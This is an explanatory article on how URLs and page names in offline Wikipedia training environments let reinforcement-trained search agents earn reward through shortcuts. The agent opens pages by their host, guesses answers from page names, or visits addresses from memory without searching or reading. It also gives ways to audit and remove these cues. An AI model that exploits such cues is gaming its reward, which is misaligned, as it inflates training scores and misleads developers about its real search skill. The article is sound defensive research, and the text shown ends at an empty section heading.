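# URLs and Page Names as Shortcuts in Training Environments for Search Agents, and How to Remove Them

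## Search agents, Wikipedia training environments and shortcuts

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by issuing searches and opening pages over many steps. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a checker compares its answer with the correct one, and an algorithm makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. The training environment consists of a document collection, a set of tools and a reward. Many of these collections are offline copies of the web made up largely of Wikipedia articles, each with a URL such as `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Marie_Curie`. A person or a language model can tell from this URL, without opening the page, that it is a Wikipedia article about Marie Curie.

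An agent may therefore learn to rely on addresses instead of searching and reading, and score higher in training than its skill warrants. One remedy is URL obfuscation, which replaces the addresses shown to the agent so that they no longer reveal a page's source, subject, or both. *REDSearcher* (2026), which describes a framework for training search agents, includes such a step to keep the model from "being biased by Wikipedia's URL patterns". It reports no experiment that isolates the step's effect.

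### One episode, from question to reward

Most search agents have a search tool and a visit tool. In *REDSearcher*, the search tool takes queries and returns a list of results, each with a title, a short extract from the page (the snippet) and a URL. The visit tool takes a URL and a goal, a statement of what the agent is looking for. A second model usually summarises the parts of the page relevant to that goal, because whole pages would soon fill the agent's context window. One run from the question to the final answer is an episode, also called a rollout or a trajectory.

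Take an invented episode. The question is: in which country was the doctoral adviser of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize born? The agent searches for "first woman Nobel Prize doctoral adviser" and gets this list:

| Title | URL | Snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Marie_Curie` | Physicist and chemist, the first woman to win a Nobel Prize ... |
| Pierre Curie | `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Pierre_Curie` | French physicist who shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics ... |
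| Gabriel Lippmann | `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Gabriel_Lippmann` | Physicist, Nobel Prize in Physics 1908, known for colour photography ... |

It visits the first page and finds that Curie's adviser was Lippmann. It visits the third, reads that Lippmann was born in Luxembourg, and submits "Luxembourg". The Curie and Lippmann articles are evidence pages, since each holds a fact needed for the answer. The article on Pierre Curie is a distractor. A judge, often another language model, compares the submission with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1; it would have returned 0 for "France".

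This is an outcome reward: it depends on the final answer and on nothing that happened before it. An agent that happened to remember Lippmann's birthplace and opened no page at all would also get 1. To turn such rewards into learning, *REDSearcher* uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that has the agent attempt each question several times and scores every attempt against the others. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ for $K$ attempts, attempt $k$ gets the advantage

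$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The whole attempt shares that one number. A step that contributed nothing to a correct answer gets the same encouragement as the step that found it.

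Some environments give partial credit. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still rewards only the answer, but it gives partial credit for word overlap with the correct answer, and none when the overlap score is below 0.3.

*SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports how often two small open models used search tools in an offline Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several articles, the larger model averaged 5.24 searches and 0.82 opened pages per question. These were baseline models, and the snippets in this environment can be long, so the ratio may not carry over to other set-ups. But where agents open less than one page per question, they act mostly on information from the result list, which includes the URLs.

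### Why developers train offline

Search companies charge for queries, and reinforcement learning needs many of them. For example, if an agent attempts a question eight times and makes twenty tool calls per attempt, that question takes 160 calls, and a training run covers thousands of questions. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) builds an offline search engine because online search can become prohibitively expensive when the algorithm needs multiple attempts per question.

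The live web is also unreliable. *REDSearcher* mentions unstable search interfaces and crawlers that often fail because of network trouble or access restrictions. *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions limits on queries per second and tools that return inconsistent output. Such faults slow training, and they can also make the algorithm discourage sensible actions when a page fails to load and the agent answers wrongly as a result. If a developer changes the algorithm and the next training run turns out differently, the developer cannot tell whether the new algorithm or a change in the web caused the difference. A frozen collection always returns the same results for the same query.

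*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), a study of search agents that handle images as well as text, compares two models trained with identical settings for one pass over the data, one on a local Wikipedia collection and the other on live Google results. Local training took 457.3 seconds and online training took 6,017.8, about 13 times as long. The model trained online had a 1.88% advantage in accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks. The paper concludes that the local model had learned a search skill that generalises rather than the quirks of one search engine. One short run is limited support for that conclusion, and average accuracy is weak evidence of what information the agent used to choose a page.

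Li and colleagues claim less for their simulator, which they compare to a wind tunnel. They tune the algorithm on an offline Wikipedia and carry out the final training run on the live web. By their own internal checks, reward and accuracy followed similar trends in both places. (Two curves can of course rise together while the agent relies on different features in each.)

Zhang, He and colleagues point out in *SearchGym* that a static offline snapshot may not match the questions, so training can penalize correct reasoning or reward an invented answer. They have a language model write a synthetic collection instead. *REDSearcher* requires an offline environment to contain all the evidence that the questions need, along with enough irrelevant material to make that evidence hard to find. It also requires the tools to work like the real ones, so that results transfer. This last requirement explains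 why simulated search engines include addresses. Real search engines return URLs and real visit tools accept them, so the simulated tools must do the same.

### Why the collection is so often Wikipedia

Wikipedia is free to download in full, covers nearly every kind of subject, and has links between articles that are useful for writing questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns these links into a graph of entities, follows a path through the graph from article to article, and composes a question from that path. The agent searches the same Wikipedia snapshot, split into about 26 million passages, and the pipeline keeps only questions that an agent can answer with that search tool.

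Researchers also reuse Wikipedia data partly out of habit. Xiong and Zhang trace a widely reused format to a Wikipedia dump of December 2018, which earlier researchers had divided into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) still trains on a snapshot of roughly 21 million entries, and follows an earlier system, Search-R1, in returning the three best matches directly into the agent's context. An agent in that set-up never chooses a URL to open, so the problem with URLs arises only in environments where searching and visiting a page are separate steps.

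There are several of these, and they differ in ways that matter for addresses:

- Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserAgent*, run a 2022 copy of Wikipedia through Kiwix, a program for reading websites offline, with 64 browsers working in parallel on one machine. Every episode starts on Wikipedia. The agent learns by imitating recorded successful episodes, without the reinforcement learning described above.
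- *REDSearcher* mixes Wikipedia with other web pages that its developers had stored while writing questions, for a total of tens of millions of documents.
- Xiong and Zhang index 7,189,602 articles from a dump of June 2026. They built the environment for comparing agents, and they publish its result format down to the form of the URLs.

Xiong and Zhang complain that many papers state only that an agent can search Wikipedia, and omit which dump it searches and how the results look. As a result, an outsider often cannot tell whether an agent saw real URLs in training.

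### The parts of a Wikipedia address

In the URL `https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Marie_Curie`, the host is `en.wikipedia.org` and the path is `/wiki/Marie_Curie`. The host identifies the project and its language. For example, French Wikipedia is at `fr.wikipedia.org` and German Wiktionary is at `de.wiktionary.org`. The path contains the page name, with underscores for spaces and percent codes for some special characters (a double quotation mark becomes `%22`).

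The name can also show what kind of page it is. A prefix with a colon marks a namespace, a section of the site with a particular function, so `Help:URL` is a page of instructions and `Category:Disambiguation_pages` is a listing. Ordinary articles have no prefix, but some have a qualifier in brackets because no two articles may share a title. Wikipedia's disambiguation guideline gives the example of Mercury, whose meanings have separate articles with titles such as "Mercury (element)" and "Mercury (planet)". A film that shares its name with something better known, such as a novel, gets "(film)", so an agent looking for the film can rule out the novel's page from the URL path alone.

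Someone who knows the name of a subject can also usually write down the address of its Wikipedia article without looking it up, by adding the name to `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/` and replacing spaces with underscores. Few other sites have such predictable addresses. Several agents have tools that would let them open an article directly from its subject's name. The visit tool in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) accepts either the number of a link on the current page or any complete URL, and Yu and colleagues give their agent a command to go to any address. *OffSeeker* (2026) has a tool that fetches Wikipedia articles from the names of their subjects alone.

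Wikipedia also gives each page a number of up to eight digits, which stays the same when editors rename the page. Xiong and Zhang use these numbers in their result lists, where the article on the orchid genus *Brassia* appears at `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/1171017#chunk-1`. An environment can use such URLs to keep a page's subject out of the path while the host still identifies its source.

### Cues and shortcuts

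A cue is any feature the agent can see that predicts which page or action will be rewarded. A shortcut is a cue that the agent relies on and that predicts reward much less well where the agent will be used than in training.

If every page in a collection comes from Wikipedia, all results have the same host, so the host cannot help the agent choose between them. In a mixed collection, the host can help if evidence pages come from Wikipedia more often than distractors do. A subject's name in the path is harder to classify, because names in addresses are often informative on the live web too, and it is sensible for an agent to use them there. Whether the agent has learned a shortcut depends on how much less predictive the names are outside the training environment.

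The concept is older than search agents. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. (The definition above is closer to what they call a "shortcut feature".) They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned to use location, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that it should use shape instead. New examples from the same source cannot expose a shortcut, because the cue works on them as well. For the same reason, testing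 a search agent on new questions in its old environment cannot show whether it relies on a shortcut.

A classic case from real data is even closer to the problem with URLs. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers for a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy. The researchers computed which parts of each image had contributed most to the decision. For one classifier, on certain horse pictures, it was the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of them. The classifier's prediction of "horse" became much weaker when the researchers cut the tag out, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

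Like a host name, the tag marked where an item came from and happened to correlate with the right answer. The second classifier, a neural network, had access to the same tags, but its output barely changed when they were removed. It relied on the horse and rider instead, although it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, which it recognised partly by the padding added at the edges of their pictures. So the presence of a cue in the data does not show that a given model relies on it. These results are about image classifiers, so they make it only plausible that a search agent would treat addresses in the same way.

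### Two practices called obfuscation

In the literature on search agents, "obfuscation" usually refers to changes to the question. Li and colleagues use it for replacing specific names, dates or values in a question with vaguer descriptions, so that the agent cannot simply search for the words it was given. *DeepResearch-9K* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this at three levels, with 3,000 questions at each. At the first level, "Beijing" becomes "the capital of China". The second removes proper names and exact dates for one or two key entities, and the third removes them throughout. A strong agent averaged 4.30, 10.74 and 20.23 searches per question at the three levels, with accuracies of 72.47%, 71.33% and 23.73%. These differences can't be attributed to the vaguer wording alone, because the chain of facts behind the question also gets longer from level to level.

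*FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "shortcut" in a second sense, to mean an easy way to answer a question. For example, a single clue may be so specific that it identifies the answer on its own, or the model may be able to name the answer before it has found any evidence. Part of the remedy is again to blur the question, for instance by changing "1863" to "the second half of the nineteenth century".

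Removing names from a question does not remove them from the search results. One question in *DeepResearch-9K* avoids naming Mount Sinai, the monastery at its foot or the manuscript once kept there. If an agent searched an offline Wikipedia with that question and found the right article, the result would still show the manuscript's name in the address, `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Codex_Sinaiticus`. URL obfuscation changes the address without changing the question. The two practices are independent, and *REDSearcher* uses both.

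## How an address or a page name becomes a shortcut

An address can let an agent skip some reading or searching in three ways. The host can show which results tend to contain evidence. The path can name the entity the agent is looking for, or even the answer. An agent that can write an address from memory can open the page without searching. The host shortcut is the best supported of the three, because researchers have changed the source of a text while keeping the text the same.

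### The host marks pages that hold evidence

The association between host and evidence begins with how developers write questions. *REDSearcher* starts from English and Chinese Wikipedia. Its pipeline discards very short and very long articles, lists, administrative pages and articles on abstract theories, which leaves articles about concrete things. It then uses hyperlinks and Wikidata (a structured database linked to Wikipedia) to build a graph of related facts from one of these articles, and a language model turns part of the graph into a question. So at least one of the pages a question is based on is likely to be a Wikipedia article.

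Suppose someone goes through 100 result lists from an environment like this, and another 100 from the live web, with ten results in each list. The counts in this table are invented:

| Setting | Host | Results | Evidence pages among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment | Wikipedia | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Training environment | Other | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Live web | Wikipedia | 80 | 12 | 15% |
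| Live web | Other | 920 | 138 | 15% |

In the training environment, a Wikipedia result is six times as likely to be an evidence page as any other result. An agent that opens Wikipedia results first will do well there without comparing any snippets with the question. This habit doesn't help on the live web, so an agent that relies on the host has learned a shortcut.

A host other than Wikipedia might instead be the better sign of evidence in *REDSearcher*'s collection. Most articles in a Wikipedia dump are unrelated to any of the questions, whereas the collection's other pages were added because a search or a visit turned them up during question writing. Only a count can settle this, for instance with a URL-only baseline, which predicts the evidence pages from URLs alone.

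### How GRPO strengthens the habit

Because GRPO compares attempts at the same question, it can reinforce a habit of opening Wikipedia first. Suppose an agent attempts a question eight times. It succeeds in three of the four attempts where it opens the Wikipedia result first, but in only one of the four where it opens something else first.

| First page opened | Attempts | Correct | Advantages | Average advantage |
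|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia result | 4 | 3 | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +0.5 |
| Another result | 4 | 1 | +1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 |

Half of the rewards are 1 and half are 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If we ignore the small constant in the formula, a success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a failure gets −1. Each attempt's advantage applies to everything the model wrote in it, including its calls to the visit tool, so on balance the model becomes more likely to open the Wikipedia result first.

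A short calculation gives the size of this push. Let $w_k$ be 1 if attempt $k$ opens the Wikipedia result first and 0 if it does not. Suppose a single number $z$ controls that choice, so that the agent opens Wikipedia first with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. (A real model has billions of parameters, and they affect many choices at once.) The derivative of the log-probability of the choice in attempt $k$ is $w_k - p$. Weighting it by the advantage and averaging over the $K$ attempts gives

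$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k\,(w_k - p) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, w)}{\sigma}$$

where $\operatorname{Cov}(r, w)$ is the covariance of reward and choice within the group. The probability $p$ drops out because the advantages add up to zero. In the example the covariance is 0.125, so the push is 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25. *REDSearcher* also limits how much credit an attempt can earn for moving the model further from its previous version, which restrains the size of an update and leaves its direction alone.

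This formula gives the same update regardless of why the choice and the reward go together. Even if the agent chose the Wikipedia snippet because it was clearly the most relevant, the model might become more inclined to choose relevant snippets, results from that host, or both. As long as relevance and host both predict success on later questions, the reward cannot separate them.

The imbalance on a single question could be chance. If the four successes were distributed at random among the eight attempts, three or more would be Wikipedia attempts in 17 of 70 cases, or about 24%. The opposite imbalance would be just as common, so over thousands of questions the effects of chance roughly cancel, while those of a real association add up. Questions that the agent always or never answers correctly have no effect, since every attempt has an advantage of zero. A strong open model, DeepSeek-V3.2,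 answers about 40% of *REDSearcher*'s questions correctly, so many questions are likely to produce both successes and failures.

In this example, an agent's score can also rise without any gain in skill. Attempts that open Wikipedia first succeed 75% of the time and the others 25%, so an agent that splits its attempts evenly scores 50%. If training makes it open Wikipedia first in 90% of attempts and changes nothing else, its score rises to 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. On a live web where both kinds of attempt succeed half the time, it would still score 50%.

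No one has measured how large this gap is in a real search agent. The closest experiments test how models treat the source of a text but do not compare an agent's training scores with and without Wikipedia addresses.

Imitation can teach the same habit. Before reinforcement learning, *REDSearcher* fine-tunes its model on recorded episodes, keeping only those that end in a correct answer. Of the eight attempts above, this filter would keep four, three of which open Wikipedia first, so the share that open Wikipedia first would rise from 50% to 75%. *REDSearcher* keeps one episode per question, so any such imbalance would appear across questions. It records these episodes on the live web, where the association may be weaker, but an earlier training stage uses long episodes from a simulated environment built from Wikipedia and web-crawl dumps.

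### Changing the source while keeping the text

GRPO can only strengthen choices the agent already sometimes makes, so it matters whether language models favour some sources before search training.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on pairs of texts, including news stories, research articles and product listings. The texts in each pair had the same meaning, and only the source attached to each was changed. If the models chose on content alone, every source would win about half of its comparisons. Several models consistently preferred some sources, and larger models tended to have stronger preferences.

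These preferences varied by subject, so they were more specific than a general preference for famous names. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of the time when the papers were about health and medicine, but 19% when they were about computer vision. A search agent could likewise learn that a particular host is a good sign for biographies but a poor one for product prices.

The preferences also carried over to web addresses, and many models ranked sources in much the same order by URL as by name. The two rankings agreed less when an identifier looked unlike the name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, but 51% under the address of its X account, `x.com/apfactcheck`. A model may therefore fail to identify a source from an unfamiliar address, even if it can easily identify the source by name.

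*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compares information that has a named source with information that has none. After the researchers removed every mention of sources from the instructions, 9 of 13 models still preferred information from institutional sources, though less strongly than before.

In these experiments the models choose between texts supplied by the researchers. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a search agent's situation. It tested twelve models with a web search tool on 4,822 requests for products, hotels or scientific papers. The agent saw up to ten results at a time, each with a title, an extract and a URL, and picked those that fitted the request. A separate model judged which requirements each result met, without seeing URLs or source names, so the researchers could compare equally good results from different sites. They also rotated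 each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

All twelve models preferred some sites and avoided others. To find out how much the address contributed, the researchers showed eleven of the models the same lists with URLs and source names hidden, with only the URLs shown, and with both shown. Showing both rather than neither raised the preference score by an average of 5.8 percentage points for preferred sites and lowered it by 5.9 for avoided ones. In nine of the eleven models, the URLs alone accounted for more than 80% of this increase in the gap between preferred and avoided sites. The models saw the whole URL, so part of the effect could come from the path.

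Another experiment swapped the displayed sources of two equally good results but left their titles and extracts unchanged. Every model in every domain chose a given item more often when it was shown with the preferred source, by between 2.5 and 64.7 percentage points. The effect was largest for products, at 19.2 points or more. For scientific papers, it ranged from 8.8 to 21.4 points. Three of the twelve effects measured for hotels were not statistically significant at the 1% level.

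A preference for a site could outweigh a difference in quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the worse one a median of 68% of the time across models and domains. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when there was no clear preference between them. This comparison used the original results, so differences in the texts that the judge did not capture may also have contributed.

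None of this shows where the preferences came from, so Song and colleagues created some themselves. They labelled real products with invented sources, such as Kelto-Varnis. They then trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the response marked as better in each pair. That response always chose the product that better met the request. They varied only how often one of the invented sources appeared on that product, then tested the models on pairs of equally suitable products.

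| How often the source labelled the better product in training | How often models chose that source between equally good products |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% |

This is the best evidence that training can turn a host into a shortcut. The models learned to use the source as well as the product description, even though the description alone determined the right choice in every training pair.

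The same method also removed an existing preference for Amazon. Before training, the models chose Amazon over three rival shops 53.7% to 62.7% of the time when the products were equally good. After training in which Amazon had the better product in exactly half of the pairs, they chose it 49.7% to 51.9% of the time. URL obfuscation similarly tries to break the association between a host and the pages that earn reward.

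A search agent's training differs from this experiment in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. DPO trains the model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, while GRPO spreads one reward over a long episode. GRPO's noisier signal might slow the learning of any cue, or it might favour a simple cue such as the host over careful reading. Song and colleagues' agents could not open pages, so they could not discover that a result was a poor choice. Wikipedia is also not among the twenty most frequent sources they list for each domain.

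Song and colleagues noticed that when a product's price was missing, models would reason that a certain shop was usually cheap. This finding applies closely to an agent deciding which page to open, because the agent has not yet seen most of the information it needs. Adding the same acceptable price to both products made all five models tested choose the preferred source less often, by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points. Telling the models that the URL had no relation to the price changed their choices by at most 1.3 points. Khan and colleagues likewise had little success asking models to disregard their source preferences, so an extra line in the prompt is unlikely to solve the problem.

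In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six search engines built on language models, and to Google and Bing. The engines built on language models spread their citations somewhat more evenly across sites and favoured less popular ones. Of all the sites in the results, 37% appeared only in those from the engines built on language models. This is evidence against a general preference for well-known sites, but the study observed only which sites the engines cited, so it cannot separate the effect of a page's address from the effect of the page itself. It also has little bearing on whether training in an offline Wikipedia makes an agent favour Wikipedia.

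### The path names the entity

An agent asked where Gabriel Lippmann was born can correctly pick `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Gabriel_Lippmann` out of a result list by its name. This kind of matching is unusually reliable on Wikipedia, because the site generally has one main article per subject and its biographies usually include basic facts such as a birthplace. On the live web, many pages can have the same name in their path, including shop listings, pages about namesakes and copies of old articles. An agent that has learned to open whichever page has the right name, without checking the snippet for the fact it needs, will open more useless pages there than on Wikipedia.

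The URL path can also reveal the answer. Suppose an invented question asks in which city two governments negotiated a treaty, and the search results list ten Wikipedia articles, three of them about cities. An agent can name one of the three without opening a page. If one of them is correct, a random guess will succeed a third of the time, and GRPO gives a correct guess the same reward as a correct answer found by reading. Guessing earns more reward on average only if reading succeeds less than a third of the time, which is quite possible for a weak model early in training, on questions that a strong model answers correctly only 40% of the time.

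*REDSearcher* discards questions that a language model can answer without any tools, to prevent guessing from memory. This filter does not catch guesses from search results, because a model without tools has no result list to guess from. Another filter may make such guesses easier. It runs a web search for the question itself and keeps the question only if the answer appears in the snippets of the top 50 results. This ensures that the web supports the answer, but it also means that a search can bring up the answer's name. If the answer has its own Wikipedia article and that article is among the results, an unaltered URL will also contain the name.

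Removing the name from the path would only partly solve this, since the result's title usually repeats it.

The evidence for this kind of shortcut is indirect and older than today's language models. In *Automatic Versus Human Navigation in Information Networks*, West and Leskovec (2012) wrote programs that had to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links, within a 4,604-article selection for schools. At each step, the learning programs scored every linked article with a weighted sum of a few numbers, including how many links it had, how similar its words and links were to the target's, and how far it was from the target in the category tree. One program learned its weights by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every other step.

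On 1,200 pairs of articles from an online game, the best programs needed about 1.5 times the minimum number of clicks, while people needed about twice the minimum. Similarity to the target had the most influence at nearly every step. A program that simply chose articles with many links needed 20 times the minimum.

On Wikipedia, a crude rule such as "move to whatever looks most like the target" works well, and a program can learn one from reward alone. An agent trained there might learn something similar instead of working out where a fact is likely to be. However, the programs received only similarity scores computed from the full text of the linked articles, and such a score contains far more information than the article's name.

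The human players are in some ways a better comparison. They could not read an article before clicking on it, so they relied on the link, the page they were on and their own knowledge. A language model also has a good deal of such knowledge. But people finished only 46% of the games they started, so the figure of twice the minimum leaves out many failures. The players also knew the name of their target, whereas an agent with a deliberately vague question first has to work it out.

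### The agent writes an address from memory

Once an agent has read that Marie Curie's adviser was Gabriel Lippmann, it can enter the address of his article in the visit tool without running another search. The visit is unlisted if that address has not appeared in any search result or opened page. An unlisted visit succeeds if the environment lets the agent open any page in its collection.

The agent can also use unlisted visits to test guesses. If it thinks of three people who might have been Curie's adviser, it can open all three articles and see which one fits. It then never has to write a query that tells the candidates apart, which is a skill the training should teach.

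An outcome reward gives no bonus for skipping a search, but shorter episodes may still succeed more often. *REDSearcher* clears the record of past tool calls when it fills too much of the context window, and the agent restarts from the question. An agent that takes fewer steps is less likely to lose what it has found. If unlisted visits correlate with success for this reason, GRPO will reinforce them.

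Training can also give the model practice in writing these addresses. *REDSearcher*'s fine-tuning excludes tool output, including the URLs in result lists, from the training loss, but it still trains the model to reproduce its own visit calls, each of which contains a URL. If most of the recorded visits were to Wikipedia, the model would repeatedly practise writing Wikipedia addresses.

Working out a page's address from a name still helps on the live web, where `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Gabriel_Lippmann` also works, whereas the advantage of a particular host disappears there. The habit becomes a problem when the evidence is in a company filing or a local newspaper, whose address the agent cannot work out from a name. The agent may then try addresses that do not exist or settle for a Wikipedia article that lacks the fact, and it will have had less practice at searching.

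*Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can name a web page from memory. It used real search queries from people who wanted one particular page, such as "nyt connections" for the puzzle at `nytimes.com/games/connections`. Each query had a page that received at least ten clicks and at least half of the query's clicks. On a sample of 5,000 queries, the best of the leading language models named the right page for 37.5% of the traffic without a search tool.

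The researchers also trained a much smaller model on records of which pages people had clicked, and it reached 59.6% on the full traffic. We can learn little about unlisted visits from that score, because the model produces a pair of codes that identifies an entry in a table of 201 million real addresses instead of writing a URL. It therefore cannot name a page that does not exist, which Xu and colleagues note ordinary language models can do.

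The 37.5% is more relevant, though it could be too high or too low for Wikipedia articles. It could be too high because the measure gives more weight to common searches, and a model may be worse at recalling obscure pages. It could be too low because an agent can work out a Wikipedia article's address from a general rule, which nobody could do for the *New York Times* puzzle. The agent is more likely to get a Wikipedia address wrong when the title has a qualifier in brackets or uses an unexpected form of the name.

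In experiments with up to 32 million URLs, Xu and colleagues also found that how well a model remembered the link between a query and a page depended on how often it had seen the link and how late in training. The number of other links it had learned made no difference. If the same is true of search agents, repeated visits to the same offline articles would help agents remember the articles' addresses. That is a considerable leap, since Xu and colleagues trained their models specifically to retrieve pages. Counting unlisted visits over the course of training would show whether an agent is coming to rely on remembered addresses. An environment can prevent unlisted visits by opening only pages whose addresses it has already shown.

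## Measuring what addresses reveal and deciding what to hide

Before training anything, a developer can measure how much an environment's addresses reveal. *REDSearcher* explains why it hides URLs but does not report how many of the evidence pages in its collection come from Wikipedia. Counting them takes little effort compared with a training run, and may show that hiding URLs is unnecessary or that other fields reveal the same information.

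### Listing what the agent sees

The audit should begin with the exact text the model receives, because addresses can turn up in unexpected places. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) describes an agent that operates websites through a browser. Its record of past steps includes the name and URL of the page for each step. If a developer replaced URLs only in search results, a record like this could still contain the originals. Searching the logs of about a hundred episodes for real host names would find most such leaks, provided the sample includes episodes with failed tool calls.

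For each field, the developer notes whether it reveals the page's source, the entity the page is about, or the route by which the page entered the collection. The route is easy to overlook. In a mixed collection like *REDSearcher*'s, Wikipedia articles and other web pages may differ in snippet length or heading style. If pages from one route contain more of the evidence, an agent could learn to recognise them by their format even after the developer has replaced every URL.

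SimpleWikiSearch is a good worked example because Xiong and Zhang document exactly what the agent sees. They split longer articles into chunks, and each search result has a title, the URL of a chunk and a snippet. All the pages come from one Wikipedia dump, so the last column of this table describes what would happen if someone added web pages in a different format.

| Field | Example | Reveals the source? | Reveals the entity? | Would reveal pipeline origin in a mixed collection? |
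|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | `en.wikipedia.org` | Yes | No | Yes |
| Path | `/wiki/1171017` | Probably, from `/wiki/` | No | Yes |
| Chunk number | `#chunk-1` | No | No | Yes, if other pages lack one |
| Title | Brassia | Sometimes, as in "Mercury (planet)" | Yes | Rarely |
| Snippet layout | "Section 0: Preamble" | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Snippet text | "Brassia is a genus of orchids ..." | Often, from its style | Usually | Possibly |
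| First line of an opened chunk | "Scout Tufankjian (chunk 1/2)" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Link text | None, because the cleaning step removes link markup | No | No | Yes, if other pages keep their links |

The numeric path hides the name *Brassia*, but the title appears right beside it, so an agent can still choose results by name. The number makes it hard to write an article's address from memory, but an agent that knows the name can look up the article in one call with the search tool's titles-only option. The environment also uses an index of titles to find pages and resolve URLs, so a developer should test whether `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Brassia` opens the article too. If it does, the numeric paths do not prevent unlisted visits.

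Page numbers also reveal a little information, because Wikipedia assigns them roughly in order of creation. The article on the genus *Brassia* is number 1171017, while the one on the species *Brassia allenii* is number 49420403. Older articles tend to cover better-known subjects, so if question writers prefer either famous or obscure subjects, page numbers will help predict the evidence pages, though probably only weakly.

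Xiong and Zhang keep the Wikipedia host to make the URLs readable. This does little harm in their environment because every result has the same host. If someone reused the format in a collection that mixed sources, the host would show which results came from Wikipedia.

Error messages belong in the inventory too. If a visit tool returns "article not in dump" for a missing Wikipedia page and "connection failed" for any other missing page, the wording reveals the source. Even if the message is uniform, the agent can learn whether a page is in the collection. This could matter in an environment like *REDSearcher*'s, where the pages from outside the Wikipedia dump came from searches and visits during question writing. An agent that guessed the address of such a page and saw it open would have reason to think the page was related to one of the questions.

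### Counting evidence by host

The host is the easiest part of a URL to measure because a few hosts account for many of the results. The developer collects result lists from the training environment, marks the evidence pages, and counts how many of each host's results are evidence. Repeating the count on result lists from the live web, or wherever the agent will work, shows whether the same relation between host and evidence holds there.

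Suppose that 5% of results are evidence pages in both settings. In training, 90% of evidence pages and 30% of distractors come from Wikipedia. At deployment, the figures are 20% and 10%. For 1,000 results in each setting, these invented percentages give the following counts:

| Setting | Wikipedia results | Evidence pages among them | Other results | Evidence pages among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
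| Training | 330 | 45 (13.6%) | 670 | 5 (0.75%) |
| Deployment | 105 | 10 (9.5%) | 895 | 40 (4.5%) |

A Wikipedia result is about 18 times as likely as any other result to be an evidence page in training, but only about twice as likely at deployment.

Even in training, 86% of the Wikipedia results are distractors, so the host is a poor guide to which page to open, though it is much more useful for ruling pages out. An agent that skips everything outside Wikipedia avoids 670 of the 1,000 results and misses only 5 of the 50 evidence pages. At deployment, the same habit would make it miss 40 of the 50.

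These ratios depend partly on how common evidence pages are, which makes them awkward for comparing environments. The odds ratio avoids this problem. If a share $a$ of evidence pages and a share $b$ of distractors come from Wikipedia, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means the host carries no information about which pages hold evidence. In the example, the odds ratio is 9 / 0.43 = 21 in training and 0.25 / 0.11 = 2.25 at deployment. These values would stay the same if evidence pages made up 1% of the results instead of 5%.

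A thousand results may not be enough for a precise estimate. The training odds ratio is based on only five evidence pages from outside Wikipedia, and its standard 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 53. The true uncertainty is larger, because results for the same question tend to be similar. To account for this, a developer can repeatedly draw whole questions at random from the sample and recalculate the odds ratio each time. In this example, even the low end of the interval is well above the deployment value, so a more precise estimate would not change the conclusion.

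A host can also be a good sign for one subject and a poor one for another, as Khan and colleagues found with medical and computer-vision papers. An overall odds ratio near 1 can hide two strong relations that cancel out, so separate counts for each kind of question are useful.

### The URL-only baseline

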